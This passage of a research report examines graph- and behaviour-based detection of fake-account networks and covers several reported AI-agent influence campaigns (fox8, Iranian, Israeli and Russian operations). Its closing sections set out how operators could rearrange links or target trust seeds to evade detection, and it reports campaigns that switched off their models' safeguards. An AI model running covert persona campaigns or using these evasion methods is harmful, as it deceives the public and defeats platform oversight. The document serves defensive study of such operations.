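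Most of the fakes that did have such friends belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links inside the group and 9.8 million to genuine users. An average member had about four fake friends and 155 genuine ones. The inside-to-outside ratio r is therefore about 0.03, roughly the same as for the Russian accounts' comments on Reddit, and the conductance is 97%. Under the hidden-community model, the signal would be about 0.11, well below 1/e (0.37), so even belief propagation should not be able to find this group from friendships alone.

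The links between fake accounts seem to have arisen by accident. Operators used commercial tools to find popular users and send them friend requests. Fakes that collected many friends became popular themselves, so the tools sometimes picked them, and fakes accepted nearly every request they received. Among 1,000 fakes that Yang and colleagues examined, links to other fakes were scattered almost at random through each account's sequence of new friendships. An operator who wanted the accounts to look established would have linked them to one another first.

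Tuenti was invitation-only. Cao and colleagues point out that every new account therefore had at least one link, to whoever had invited it. An operator who used old fakes to invite new ones would create chains of links, which may explain the tree-like groups. On RenRen anyone could register, and a fake could send all its requests to real people. Most large platforms now have open registration too, so RenRen is probably the better guide to them.

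Part of the contrast comes from how each platform found its fakes. RenRen's bans came mostly from spam filters, address tracking and user complaints, which can catch a fake account regardless of its connections. The Tuenti sample came from a method that can find only poorly connected accounts. Still, Alvisi and colleagues accept that a gap remains between the theory of such defences and the attacks on RenRen.

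Behaviour exposed the RenRen fakes much better than friendships did. Real people accepted 26% of the friend requests that fakes sent, compared with 79% of those from genuine users. A simple rule combined this acceptance rate with the number of requests sent and how often an account's friends knew one another. It correctly labelled 98.7% of fakes and 99.5% of genuine users in a test with 1,000 of each. RenRen began using a version of this rule in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with it over the next six months. Two of the three measures describe an account's links, but the rule treats them as attributes of that one account and does not spread scores from one account to another.

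Similarity networks also revealed connections that friendships did not. Yang (2014) took the 237,205 fakes that had shared links before RenRen banned them and connected any two that had shared the same item. Of these fakes, 97% had at least one partner, and more than 219,000 fell into a single group. That group is too large to be one operation, and probably includes accounts that several spammers rented. When Yang connected only accounts that had shared exactly the same items, more than half still had a partner, and the largest group had 3,700 members. An investigator with one known fake could follow such connections to many others, if the matching rule was strict enough to keep campaigns apart.

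The network contained only fakes, so it does not show how many genuine users would have joined the groups by sharing popular posts. Another of Yang's comparisons suggests how to tell genuine users from fakes. On one day in February 2011, 26 of the 100 most popular blog posts on RenRen were spam. The people who shared a genuine post had about ten times as many friendships among themselves as the accounts that shared a spam post, because genuine posts spread from friend to friend. A lack of friendships among many accounts that share the same thing is therefore evidence of coordination, but a method that only spreads suspicion along friendships can't use it. Comparing behaviour can't help before the accounts act, and RenRen had banned about 64% of the fakes before they shared anything.

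### Íntegro: weakening the links of likely victims

In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues keep SybilRank's random walk but, unusually, add the behaviour of "victims", the people who accept fakes' friend requests. Operators can change how their fakes behave, but they can't control their victims' habits.

Íntegro first trains a classifier to estimate the probability that each user is a victim. At Tuenti, the training data were 60,000 genuine users who had received requests from fake accounts, half of whom had accepted. The classifier used 14 attributes that were easy to collect, and the most useful was how long the person had been a member. It was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.76.

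Íntegro then reduces the weight of the links around likely victims. If at least one end of a link has p of 0.5 or more, the weight is

2 × (1 − the larger p of the two ends)

and every other link keeps a weight of 1. A link to somebody with p = 0.95 therefore has a weight of 0.1. Trust spreads from genuine seeds in proportion to these weights, so less of it reaches the fakes. In the proved limit on fakes that outrank genuine users, the total weight of the attack edges replaces their number. If all 1,000 attack edges led to people with p = 0.95, the limit would be ten times lower than SybilRank's. With a classifier that gives everybody p = 0.5, the weights are all 1 and the method is the same as SybilRank.

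Boshmaf and colleagues compared the two methods at Tuenti in February 2014, on a graph of several million accounts active on a single day. Staff again checked 100 random accounts per block, this time in blocks of 20,000. In the lowest-ranked block, 95% of the accounts checked were fake with Íntegro and 43% with SybilRank. At those rates, 67 hours of review would find about 19,000 fakes with Íntegro and 8,600 with SybilRank. Finding 19,000 through user reports would take 1,267 hours.

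The share of fakes in SybilRank's ranking also rose again further up the list, where many of the fakes had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254. In Íntegro's ranking, only 0% to 2% of the accounts in those higher blocks were fake. This is the clearest evidence from a live platform that using behaviour and links together finds more fakes than using links alone, although it comes from one snapshot of one network.

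SybilRank did much worse in 2014 than in 2011, when every account sampled from the 50,000 it ranked lowest was fake. Boshmaf and colleagues give two reasons. The 2011 run had removed excess links from accounts with more than 800 friends, some of which were fake, and it had included dormant accounts. There may be a third reason, since they describe Tuenti as open to everyone, while Cao and colleagues had described it as invitation-only. If the rule had changed in between, new fakes no longer needed a link to an inviter.

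Íntegro also has gaps that matter for influence operations. It needs mutual friendships, so it would not suit Twitter, where follows go one way (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2016, *Íntegro*, journal version). It also ignores accounts less than 30 days old. Reviewers checked 100 such accounts and found six fakes, one of which had already befriended 103 real people. Operators who need accounts for a single event can finish within a month. The Doppelgänger amplifiers that Alethea sampled were all created on October 5, 2026, so a 30-day rule would have exempted them until early November.

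### Facebook: synchronised actions

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system at Facebook designed around operators' economic constraints. Operators have few machines and internet addresses, and their customers set deadlines, so their accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time. SynchroTrap needs neither seed accounts nor friendship links.

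SynchroTrap matches two accounts' actions if they involve the same target or internet address and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The accounts' similarity is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair as one action. If two accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of those follows match, their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts with high enough similarity and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. The table shows its results for August 2013.

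| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples | Accounts that Facebook's other systems had not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no other system to compare |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no other system to compare |

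The precision is so high partly because Facebook discarded every group with fewer than 200 accounts. Its security team had found that almost all members of larger groups were malicious. The thousand Doppelgänger amplifiers would have been above this limit, but the fifty or so personas they promoted would have been below it. According to a talk summary published by the engineering conference series @Scale (2016), LinkedIn also groups accounts, by a shared characteristic, and then scores each group as benign or malicious. This might allow it to keep smaller groups.

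Cao and colleagues argue that friendship links cannot reliably expose well-maintained fakes or hijacked accounts. A hijacked account has its owner's real friends, so it looks genuine in any analysis based on friendships. Of the accounts that the security team reviewed after they installed rogue apps, 43% had been taken over with malware, 21% had been taken over by tricking their owners, and only 29% were fakes.

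They tested the argument by running SybilRank on Facebook's friendship graph and checking where the accounts SynchroTrap had caught ranked. About 40% of the accounts caught through logins were at the very bottom, as were about 15% of those caught through each of the other actions. Of the app installers, 80% were in the lowest quarter. The friendship graph therefore contains information about these accounts, but the lowest quarter of a platform with over 600 million daily users is far too many people to investigate. Some of the photo uploaders ranked near the top, presumably because spam photos reach more people from a well-connected account.

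Facebook later returned to friendship data in the form of friend requests. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes SybilEdge, which judges a new account by whom it sends requests to and how they respond. A request is more suspicious if fake accounts choose its recipient more often than genuine users do, and the response counts for more if the recipient responds differently to fake and genuine accounts. On Facebook data, SybilEdge reached an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests. It relies on the same kind of evidence as Íntegro, but it can assess the new accounts that Íntegro leaves out.

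*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu et al., 2021) describes a broader system that gives each account a long list of features summarising the attributes and behaviour of its direct and indirect neighbours in the graph. An operator can easily edit one profile, but it's much harder to control what all the neighbours look like. The model learns first from many imprecise automatic labels and then from a small number of careful human ones. Facebook estimated that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other systems achieved. This figure is more useful than an AUC because it measures what the graph added on a platform that already had many other defences. But both systems learn from large sets of labelled accounts, which an investigator with three or four known fakes does not have.

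### Reviewers, appeals and fakes that nobody found

The precision figures above that come from manual checks measure agreement with human reviewers. At Tuenti's rate of 250 to 350 accounts an hour, a reviewer spent about 10 to 14 seconds on each account. The checks included comparing the profile photo with the stated age, reading posts and looking at the person's friends. That was probably enough for bulk spam accounts in 2011. Generative AI has since made convincing profiles much easier to fake, so reviewers would need longer per account or would make more mistakes. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues proposed crowdsourcing the work and tested how well people recognise fakes. Experts were nearly always right, but the accuracy of paid crowd workers varied widely, so any estimate of review hours saved depends on the reviewers' accuracy.

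Appeals provide a separate check on wrongful bans. During two weeks in December 2010, RenRen received about 50 complaints a day from owners of banned accounts, about 1.5% of the accounts it banned. Yang and colleagues report that 48% of the complaints came from fakes whose operators wanted them back, and that most of the others concerned hijacked accounts. They treat 1.5% as an upper limit on wrongful bans, which would be right only if everyone who was wrongly banned complained. Complaints that did not come from fakes amount to about 0.8% of bans, so if only one in five wrongly banned people complained, the true rate would be about 4%. Operators can get past measures lighter than a ban. Facebook sent the accounts that SynchroTrap caught a puzzle or a text-message check, and SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of them a second time, in some cases because they had passed the check.

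No deployment reports what share of all fakes it found. Tuenti estimated this by inspecting a random sample of the whole network, but it kept the result confidential. It also withheld the upper part of the Íntegro ranking because readers could have used it to work out the total number of fakes. Cao and colleagues published the shares of fakes only for the lowest 650,000 accounts in the 2011 ranking, which leaves about 10.6 million others. If 2% of those were fake, SybilRank would have missed about 210,000 fakes there, more than the 180,000 it found among the lowest 200,000.

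SynchroTrap found roughly 2.2 million malicious accounts on Facebook in a month, and Facebook's other systems had missed 1.9 million of them. This gives some idea of how many accounts a platform can miss without knowing it.

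## Observation: what AI-run campaigns have looked like

Evidence on AI-run campaigns is recent and much more limited than the measurements from Tuenti, RenRen and Facebook. Companies usually report how many accounts they removed and what those accounts posted, but seldom publish who followed or replied to whom. Researchers therefore have to use follower counts and descriptions of tactics to estimate how far a random walk from one known account would have reached.

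### Two early cases

In spring 2023, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests. Their paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, reports that 9,112 accounts had posted the phrase over nearly seven months. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three became known as the fox8 botnet, after one of the sites, fox8.news.

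Yang and Menczer in effect walked from a few suspicious accounts to a rare feature those accounts shared, and from there to everyone else who shared it. Only one in eight of the accounts that posted the refusal belonged to fox8, so a step through that phrase would mostly have reached people outside the network. The websites worked far better, although only about 3% of an average bot's tweets linked to them. With about 150 tweets per bot, four or five tweets were enough to identify an account.

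A walk along follows would have done worse than Yang and Menczer's description of the botnet's follow network as very dense suggests. Each bot followed about 13 others in the group, but it also followed about 127 accounts outside the group and had about 60 followers there. Counting follows in both directions, about 13% of a bot's links stayed inside the botnet, so the inside-to-outside ratio r is 0.14 and the conductance is 87%.

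That is still about five times the r of the RenRen fakes. Under the hidden-community model, the signal is between 1 and 4, depending on how many follows were mutual. Belief propagation needs a signal of only 0.37, so it should find this group even though a plain walk would leave the group on most steps. The true r may be higher than 0.14, because bots that never accidentally posted a refusal are missing from the 1,140 and count as outsiders in this estimate.

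The second case is a Russian bot farm on X. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts and seized two domains. The state news network RT had developed the farm, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, who promoted messages that suited the Russian government. X suspended the remaining accounts. The announcement does not cover who followed or reposted whom, so it gives no basis for estimating r. Investigators with a search warrant may not need such links, since registration and login records can tie accounts together even if the accounts never interact.

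### Agents that comment on strangers' posts

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on open Chinese models. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with posts about politics. The officials considered the campaigns crude.

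*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, reports that agents in the Iranian campaign posed as Americans and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts. One of the Israeli campaigns belonged to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm. Its accounts replied to posts and comments about Israel's national election and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

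IntelEye disputes part of this. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a report on the same investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek says the firm bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 worked. He describes the project as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but he says they had little success. At the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid in 2025, 10,000 accounts would cost about €130 on X or €860 on Facebook, so the purchase alone is weak evidence of the budget's size.

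Meta removed an Iranian network in 2026 that closely resembles the one in the Times. It had 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, which posed as Americans in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego and tagged journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed it. The two are probably the same network, though neither Meta nor the Times says so. If they are, the Iranian campaign was very small on Meta's platforms, and how autonomously it ran is uncertain. Meta mentions some AI-generated content but no agents that opened accounts, and it wrote in the same report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively. The Times relies on unnamed officials for its stronger claim about autonomy.

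The follower count alone limits r. The 31 Instagram accounts had at least 2,560 followers each on average, and at most 30 of those could be other members, so at most about 1% of an average account's followers were in the group. The followers also chose to follow these accounts, so a method that spreads trust from genuine users would have placed the accounts among popular real people.

Accounts that mainly comment on strangers' posts are hard to find with any random walk over replies. Suppose 1% of the accounts discussing an election are agents, and each agent picks whom to answer at random. Then 1% of an agent's replies go to other agents, the same share as for a genuine commenter, so replies can't be used to tell who belongs to the group.

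The agents' choice of targets might link them to each other. If a controller sends 1,000 agents to comment on 50 posts each, chosen at random from a list of 1,000, two agents share 2.5 posts on average. Two real people who each comment on 50 posts chosen at random from 100,000 share 0.025 on average. Real people crowd onto popular posts, which narrows the gap, and IntelEye has not published how its agents chose their targets. Still, a similarity network built from shared targets seems a better place to start a walk from an agent like this than its replies.

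Another Israeli network, which Meta judged to be a business working for several clients, did have links between its own accounts. It had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. A few main accounts posed as local news outlets, activists or religious groups in countries including France and Togo. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

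A walk can get from one child to another through the mother account, even if the children never contact each other. But real followers also comment on the mother's posts. Suppose that 50 children and 200 real followers do so. A walk that picks a commenter at random reaches another child about 20% of the time. If each child comments 20 times and each real follower once, weighting the step by the number of comments raises this to 83%. These figures are invented, but the children do have to comment more than ordinary followers to boost engagement. The mother accounts served different clients in different countries, so a walk from one of them could easily miss the others.

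### Accounts with hardly any links

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about the cost of American data centres. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, the company did not explain what the other accounts were doing or how it had connected the farm to China.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the 200 accounts. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had no engagement.

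The posts got no likes, reposts or replies, even from the other fake accounts, so a walk over replies and reposts could not have gone from one of these accounts to another. Follows might have connected them, but X did not publish any follow data. Linvill started with a few screenshots and found dozens of accounts by searching for the hashtag. This was effectively the same two-step search that found fox8, going from a known account to a rare shared item and then to other accounts that shared it.

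Some fake accounts do not even share a hashtag. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that somebody had created in bulk in Pakistan, probably to let them age and then sell them to scammers. They had few or no connections and posted little or nothing. Meta found them partly through details recorded at registration and through their names, which a program had assembled without regard for Hindi. Some names were unpronounceable strings of one repeated letter. Graph methods cannot find such accounts until their buyers start to use them.

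Recommendation systems create a different gap in detection, because they let accounts reach people with few follows or messages. A network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mostly from Uganda, impersonated charities and collected donations through a payment link in each profile. It posted distressing videos that spread by themselves. Influence operators could do the same wherever recommendations, rather than follows, determine what people see.

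### Front organisations

Some operations from 2026 used few accounts and put their effort into an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name, and others from apparently ordinary users who did little except post its articles. The institute's Substack account also replied to real writers and asked them to follow it.

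The links inside this network were mostly shared content. Accounts on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram all pointed to one website, and no single platform could see the whole pattern. Nor could any social platform see that the same ChatGPT user had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity. Each channel was aimed at a particular country, and most had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Only some of them ever mentioned the institute.

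OpenAI passed its findings to Meta, which then removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts with about 200 followers on each platform. The tip served the same purpose as a set of seeds. Without it, an investigator at Meta would have needed another reason to look at accounts with so few followers.

In October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two more campaigns. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) explains that the Iranian one invented seven journalists, placed their articles with small and medium-sized online outlets, and gave them accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and elsewhere. One of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March. A reused name is another rare shared item, and it links accounts that never interacted, across platforms and months. NPR's *OpenAI caught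 Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found stories in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did. An operator who relies on such stories needs fewer accounts, which leaves less for a graph method to find.

### How the cases compare

The table lists what an investigator with one known account could have used. "Estimate" marks a figure calculated from published counts, and "inferred" marks an interpretation of the descriptions that no source states outright.

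| Campaign | Accounts | Links between members | Whom they contacted | Shared behaviour | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 | about 13% of follow links (estimate) | mainly cryptocurrency accounts | links to three websites | leaked chatbot refusals, then the websites |
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | 968 | unpublished | users in the US and elsewhere | invented profiles, pro-Russian messages | government investigation, first lead unpublished |
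| Iranian network aimed at the US, 2026 | 35 | at most about 1% of followers (estimate) | journalists, politicians, followers of memes | US and Canadian proxy addresses | internal investigation at Meta |
| IntelEye, 2026 | about 1,000 working | few (inferred) | people discussing Israel's election | one subject, both sides of it | first lead unpublished |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network, 2026 | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | comments on the main accounts | followers of those accounts, local groups | AI-written comments on the same accounts | Meta's investigation of the region |
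| Data-centre accounts on X, 2026 | 200 of about 200,000 | no replies or reposts for at least 59 (inferred) | almost nobody | rare hashtag, same news links | X's method unpublished; Linvill used the hashtag |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | 15 on Meta, plus 9 Pages and accounts elsewhere | mostly shared content (inferred) | Substack writers, Telegram subscribers | articles from one website | AI-generated posts at OpenAI, then a tip to Meta |
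| Iranian invented journalists, 2026 | seven identities on several platforms | unpublished | editors | reused names | misuse of ChatGPT |

None of these sources describes spreading a score from seed accounts over follows or replies. Where the steps are public, as with fox8 and the data-centre accounts, investigators moved from one account to others through a rare item they shared. That favours similarity networks over interaction graphs, but the sample is biased because outside researchers can search for a hashtag or a web address, while only the platform has the complete follow graph. Platforms rarely explain how they use it.

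Meta's fraud cases provide better evidence that starting from a few known accounts works in practice. A partner company sent Meta a set of advertising accounts, and Meta investigated them and found a network of over 10,000 accounts and other assets that aimed scams at older Americans. Meta did not publish which connections its investigators followed. In another scam network, of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, the operators put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track the campaign, and ran a large number of accounts from a small number of devices. Shared strings or shared devices would make excellent edges for a walk, but influence operators sometimes avoid such links. One Iranian network used separate staff and devices for each of its media brands, and another network used clean devices and proxies to reduce overlaps.

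The size of these operations matters as much as their links. Meta described nine covert networks apart from those connected to Doppelgänger. The median network had 34 Facebook and Instagram accounts, not counting Pages, and eight of the nine had fewer than 200. SynchroTrap's minimum group size of 200 would have excluded all but the "Mother-Child" network. Most of the state-linked operations that Meta caught still looked like the work of a small office with a few dozen profiles, even though AI agents make large networks cheap.

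### AI-written text as a clue

The fox8 experiments show that AI-written text is a weak behavioural attribute, even though Meta could identify some generative AI in every network it described. Yang and Menczer ran the bots' tweets through two detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave nearly all of them a probability close to zero. OpenAI's detector gave bots a somewhat higher average score than people, and with the best cut-off it reached an F1 of 0.84 on equal numbers of bots and people.

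They then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 ordinary Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 as bots. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored even "thank you" above the cut-off. If nearly all the 1,986 were human, the detector's accuracy on genuine users (a0) was about 59%. In Saad and Nosratinia's formula, a detector with that accuracy lowers the signal that links must supply by a factor of at most 2.4, even if it recognises every fake. The classifier with 90% accuracy lowers it by a factor of 8.1.

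Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on over 1,000 features, also missed nearly all the fox8 bots. Most of these accounts were more than seven years old, used photographs stolen from real people, and had a plausible mix of posts, replies and reposts. These tests date from 2023, and newer text detectors may do better. But genuine users now write with the same models, so even a perfect detector of AI text would flag many real people.

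Leaked refusals were much stronger evidence than writing style, at least in combination with the websites, but they are easy to prevent. Operators can filter out the phrase, and the officials in the Times article reported that most of the 2026 campaigns had switched off their models' safeguards, which would leave few refusals to leak.

The company that supplies the model can see more. OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether a post is machine-written if it can match the post to a ChatGPT conversation. It can also see what language the instructions were in. In the Burke case, the operators wrote in Russian and asked for English with no trace of Russian. One article on the institute's website, probably machine-translated, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light. Such slips are rare but informative, much like obscure shared links. When operators run open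 models on private hardware, the supplier can't see their conversations. AI can also help an operation without writing any of its posts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which no analysis of accounts would reveal.

### Activists, fans and unwitting helpers

Genuine groups, such as campaigners or fans of a singer, also share the same links on the same day. The closest thing to a measurement of such a group comes from the fox8 study. Yang and Menczer compared the bots with the other 7,972 accounts that had posted ChatGPT's refusal, most of them probably people interested in AI. The chance that one bot had replied to another was 0.2%, against 0.016% for accounts in the comparison group.

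That twelvefold difference exaggerates how unusual the bots were. The comparison group was seven times larger, and in a larger group each person replies to a smaller share of the members. Multiplying by group size gives each bot about two reply partners inside its group and each comparison account about one. The comparison group also contained some bots, perhaps one account in eight judging by the hand-checked sample. Even so, a loose community with a shared interest seems to have had about half as many internal reply links per account as a botnet built partly to amplify itself. A group of committed activists would probably have more.

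The regularity of the links distinguished the botnet from real communities better than the number of links did. Bots had about 14 followers each within the botnet, with a standard deviation of 5, whereas in real communities a few people have very many followers and most have few. The bots' mix of original posts, replies and reposts also varied much less than humans' did. An investigator can check these group-wide patterns only after a walk or a similarity network has turned up a candidate group.

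In the data-centre case, X acknowledged that the fake accounts had joined a legitimate debate, and many residents share the same worries about electricity bills. According to TechRadar, Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate the opposition as a Chinese psychological operation, although Republicans led 55% of that opposition. Many of the fake posts linked to ordinary local reporting on an electricity auction, so an investigator who let suspicion spread through those links would come to suspect any resident who had shared the same article. Linvill's hashtag was a safer link because it was rare, but he searched an archive of suspended accounts, so his search could not show how many genuine users had also posted it.

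Meta tells the groups apart by whether they deceive people about their identity and coordination, whatever they post. It lists "brigading", in which people jointly harass someone, as a separate offence, and the definition of brigading does not mention fake accounts. A real fan club that floods a critic with comments may break that rule without being a covert operation. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that some cases fall in between.

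In practice, investigators following the rule look for evidence that activists would not share. Suppose that a walk through a rare link returns 100 fakes and 200 activists. A check on wording or opinions would flag both groups. If 80% of the fakes but only 1% of the activists use a proxy to hide that they live in another country, checking for proxies would leave 80 fakes and 2 activists. The rates are invented, but the example shows why the second attribute should be unrelated to whatever led the walk to the group. Account age is a less dependable check, because operators buy old accounts and the fox8 bots were mostly old. Takedown reports list the networks that investigators removed but not the genuine groups they cleared, so nobody outside the companies knows how often these judgements are wrong.

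Some operations deliberately mix with real people. One of the Iranian networks that Meta removed posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates in Africa and posted in local activist groups. The operation behind the data-centre posts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer who criticised the United States. A random walk from those personas would cast suspicion on the influencer, who may not have known who was behind them.

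The Russian campaign in OpenAI's October report is a harder case still. It ran a research centre in Latin America and hired local people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently did not know who employed them. Their names, histories and friends were presumably real. A walk from the centre's account could correctly link them to the operation they worked for, even though a behaviour classifier would correctly label them genuine.

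## Adversaries who change their links and behaviour

Several operators in the takedown reports hid shared devices or posted sparingly, but nothing published shows that they arranged their links to defeat a random walk. An operator who tried would target the assumptions behind the guarantees. These are that fakes have few genuine contacts, link to one another, and cannot reach the trusted seeds, that most accounts around a known fake are fake, and that behaviour separates fakes from everyone else. Researchers have tested most of these assumptions, and some fail much more easily than others.

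### Links to genuine users

SybilRank's limit on hidden fakes grows with the number of attack edges, so its usefulness depends on how hard those edges are to get. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested this on Facebook in 2011, in *The Socialbot Network*, with 102 socialbots, programs that each ran one fake account under common control. The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 people picked at random, and 976 of them (19%) accepted. They then sent 3,517 requests to friends of their new friends, and 55% accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to about 80%.

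After eight weeks the bots had 3,055 real users as friends, or about 30 each. Facebook had 750 million users, for which log n is about 20. With 3,055 friendships, SybilRank's theorem would therefore allow on the order of 60,000 hidden fakes, and the operation had only 102. This was long before capable language models existed, and the bots' status updates were random quotations from a website.

Boshmaf and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that such bots can have arbitrarily many connections with arbitrary users, since four in five strangers did not accept a friend request. The average bot sent 84 requests and ended up with 30 friends. A platform can see the other 54 requests, even though they don't appear in the friendship graph. Facebook blocked 20 of the bots, but only after users had flagged them as spam, and the researchers saw no sign that it had noticed the coordination.

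On Twitter, follow-backs were even easier to get from highly connected accounts. Yang and colleagues followed a group of them from ten blank accounts, and 47.8% followed back within 48 hours, so each blank account gained about 24 followers without posting anything. They had drawn the group from accounts that already had close follow ties to spammers, so the rate is probably lower among popular accounts in general.

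These easy links are concentrated in a pool of 3,818 highly connected accounts, under 1% of the dataset, which helps the defence. If a platform gave these accounts' follow-backs almost no weight, a blank account that followed 50 ordinary users would gain about one useful follower. Íntegro similarly gives less weight to the friendships of likely victims. The Facebook experiment suggests a limit to this defence, because even people picked at random accepted enough friend requests to give each bot nearly ten friends in the first phase.

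### Links inside the group

An operator can also remove the links between its own accounts, though this would not help against some older methods. Cao and colleagues compared SybilRank with EigenTrust, which restarts its walks at the genuine seeds and does not divide trust by the number of links. They raised each simulated fake's links to other fakes from 4 to 40. The extra links helped the fakes against EigenTrust, where an account with many links collects more trust, but hurt them against SybilRank because they lowered the group's conductance. An operator facing SybilRank therefore has a reason to avoid linking its accounts to each other. Most of the fakes that RenRen banned were not friends with any other fakes.

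The bound on F1 for diffusion with a classifier's labels weakens as the inside-to-outside ratio r falls. The table assumes 1,000 fake accounts with 100 outside links each, and a classifier that correctly labels 90% of fake accounts (a1 = 0.9) and 95% of other accounts (a0 = 0.95).

| r | Inside links per fake | Guaranteed F1 | Genuine users the bound lets into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.93 | 51 |
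| 0.5 | 50 | 0.87 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.59 | 1,280 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.38 | 3,110 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 37,800 |

These values come from the full version of the theorem by Back de Luca and colleagues. They are guarantees, so a real search could do better.

It could also do worse, because an operator can lower r in two ways and the theorem covers only one. If the fakes keep their inside links and add outside ones, the formula still applies. But the proof needs well over 83 inside links per member in a group of 1,000, so at r = 0.05 each fake would need more than 1,600 outside links. If the fakes drop their inside links instead, as in the table, the theorem's premise fails and nothing supports the numbers in the lower rows.

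A local search cannot recover the group in the last row. After the method removes links between accounts with different labels, each correctly labelled fake has on average 0.9 links to other correctly labelled fakes. A random graph with fewer than one link per account breaks into small pieces, and here a seed's piece would contain about ten fakes on average. Suspicion could reach the rest only through genuine users. With five inside links per fake, nearly all the correctly labelled fakes would still be connected, so a search could reach them, but most of the suspicion would leak out on the way.

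Small operations have a low r even if they make no effort to hide. The median covert network in Meta's 2026 report had 34 accounts. If all of them were friends with one another and each had 100 outside links, r would be only 0.33.

Defenders can use the history of links as well as the current graph. The Facebook bots befriended one another at the start and later dropped most of these friendships, so a snapshot taken at the end would have missed the pattern even though the platform's records still contained it. Defenders can also build a similarity network, which connects accounts that behave alike even if they never interact. To avoid detection by this method, adversaries have to disguise their behaviour rather than their links.

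### Seeds within the operator's reach

SybilRank's theorem assumes that attack edges connect to genuine accounts at random. An operator who knew the trust seeds could place attack edges near them, where there is much more trust in the early rounds.

Cao and colleagues simulated attackers who link to genuine accounts near a trusted seed. They added 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts and connected the two groups with 200 attack edges. They attached these edges at random to the k genuine accounts nearest to one seed, and varied k from 10,000, the whole sample, down to 1,000. Every method they tested lost accuracy as k fell. SybilRank was the most stable, because it does not keep returning trust to the area around the seeds, but it also got worse when k was small.

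This was a mild attack, because the nearest 1,000 accounts are still a tenth of the sample and the operator targeted only one of SybilRank's 50 seeds. A direct link to a seed would do far more damage on a large platform. A graph like Tuenti's has 1.4 billion friendships and about 250 friends per account. If one unit is the trust that a genuine account eventually holds per link, the total is 2.8 billion units, and each of 100 seeds starts with 28 million. A seed sends about 114,000 units to each friend in the first round, while an ordinary attack edge carries about 16 units over the whole run. One friendship with a seed could therefore give about 5,700 fakes, with 20 links each, as much trust per link as genuine accounts.

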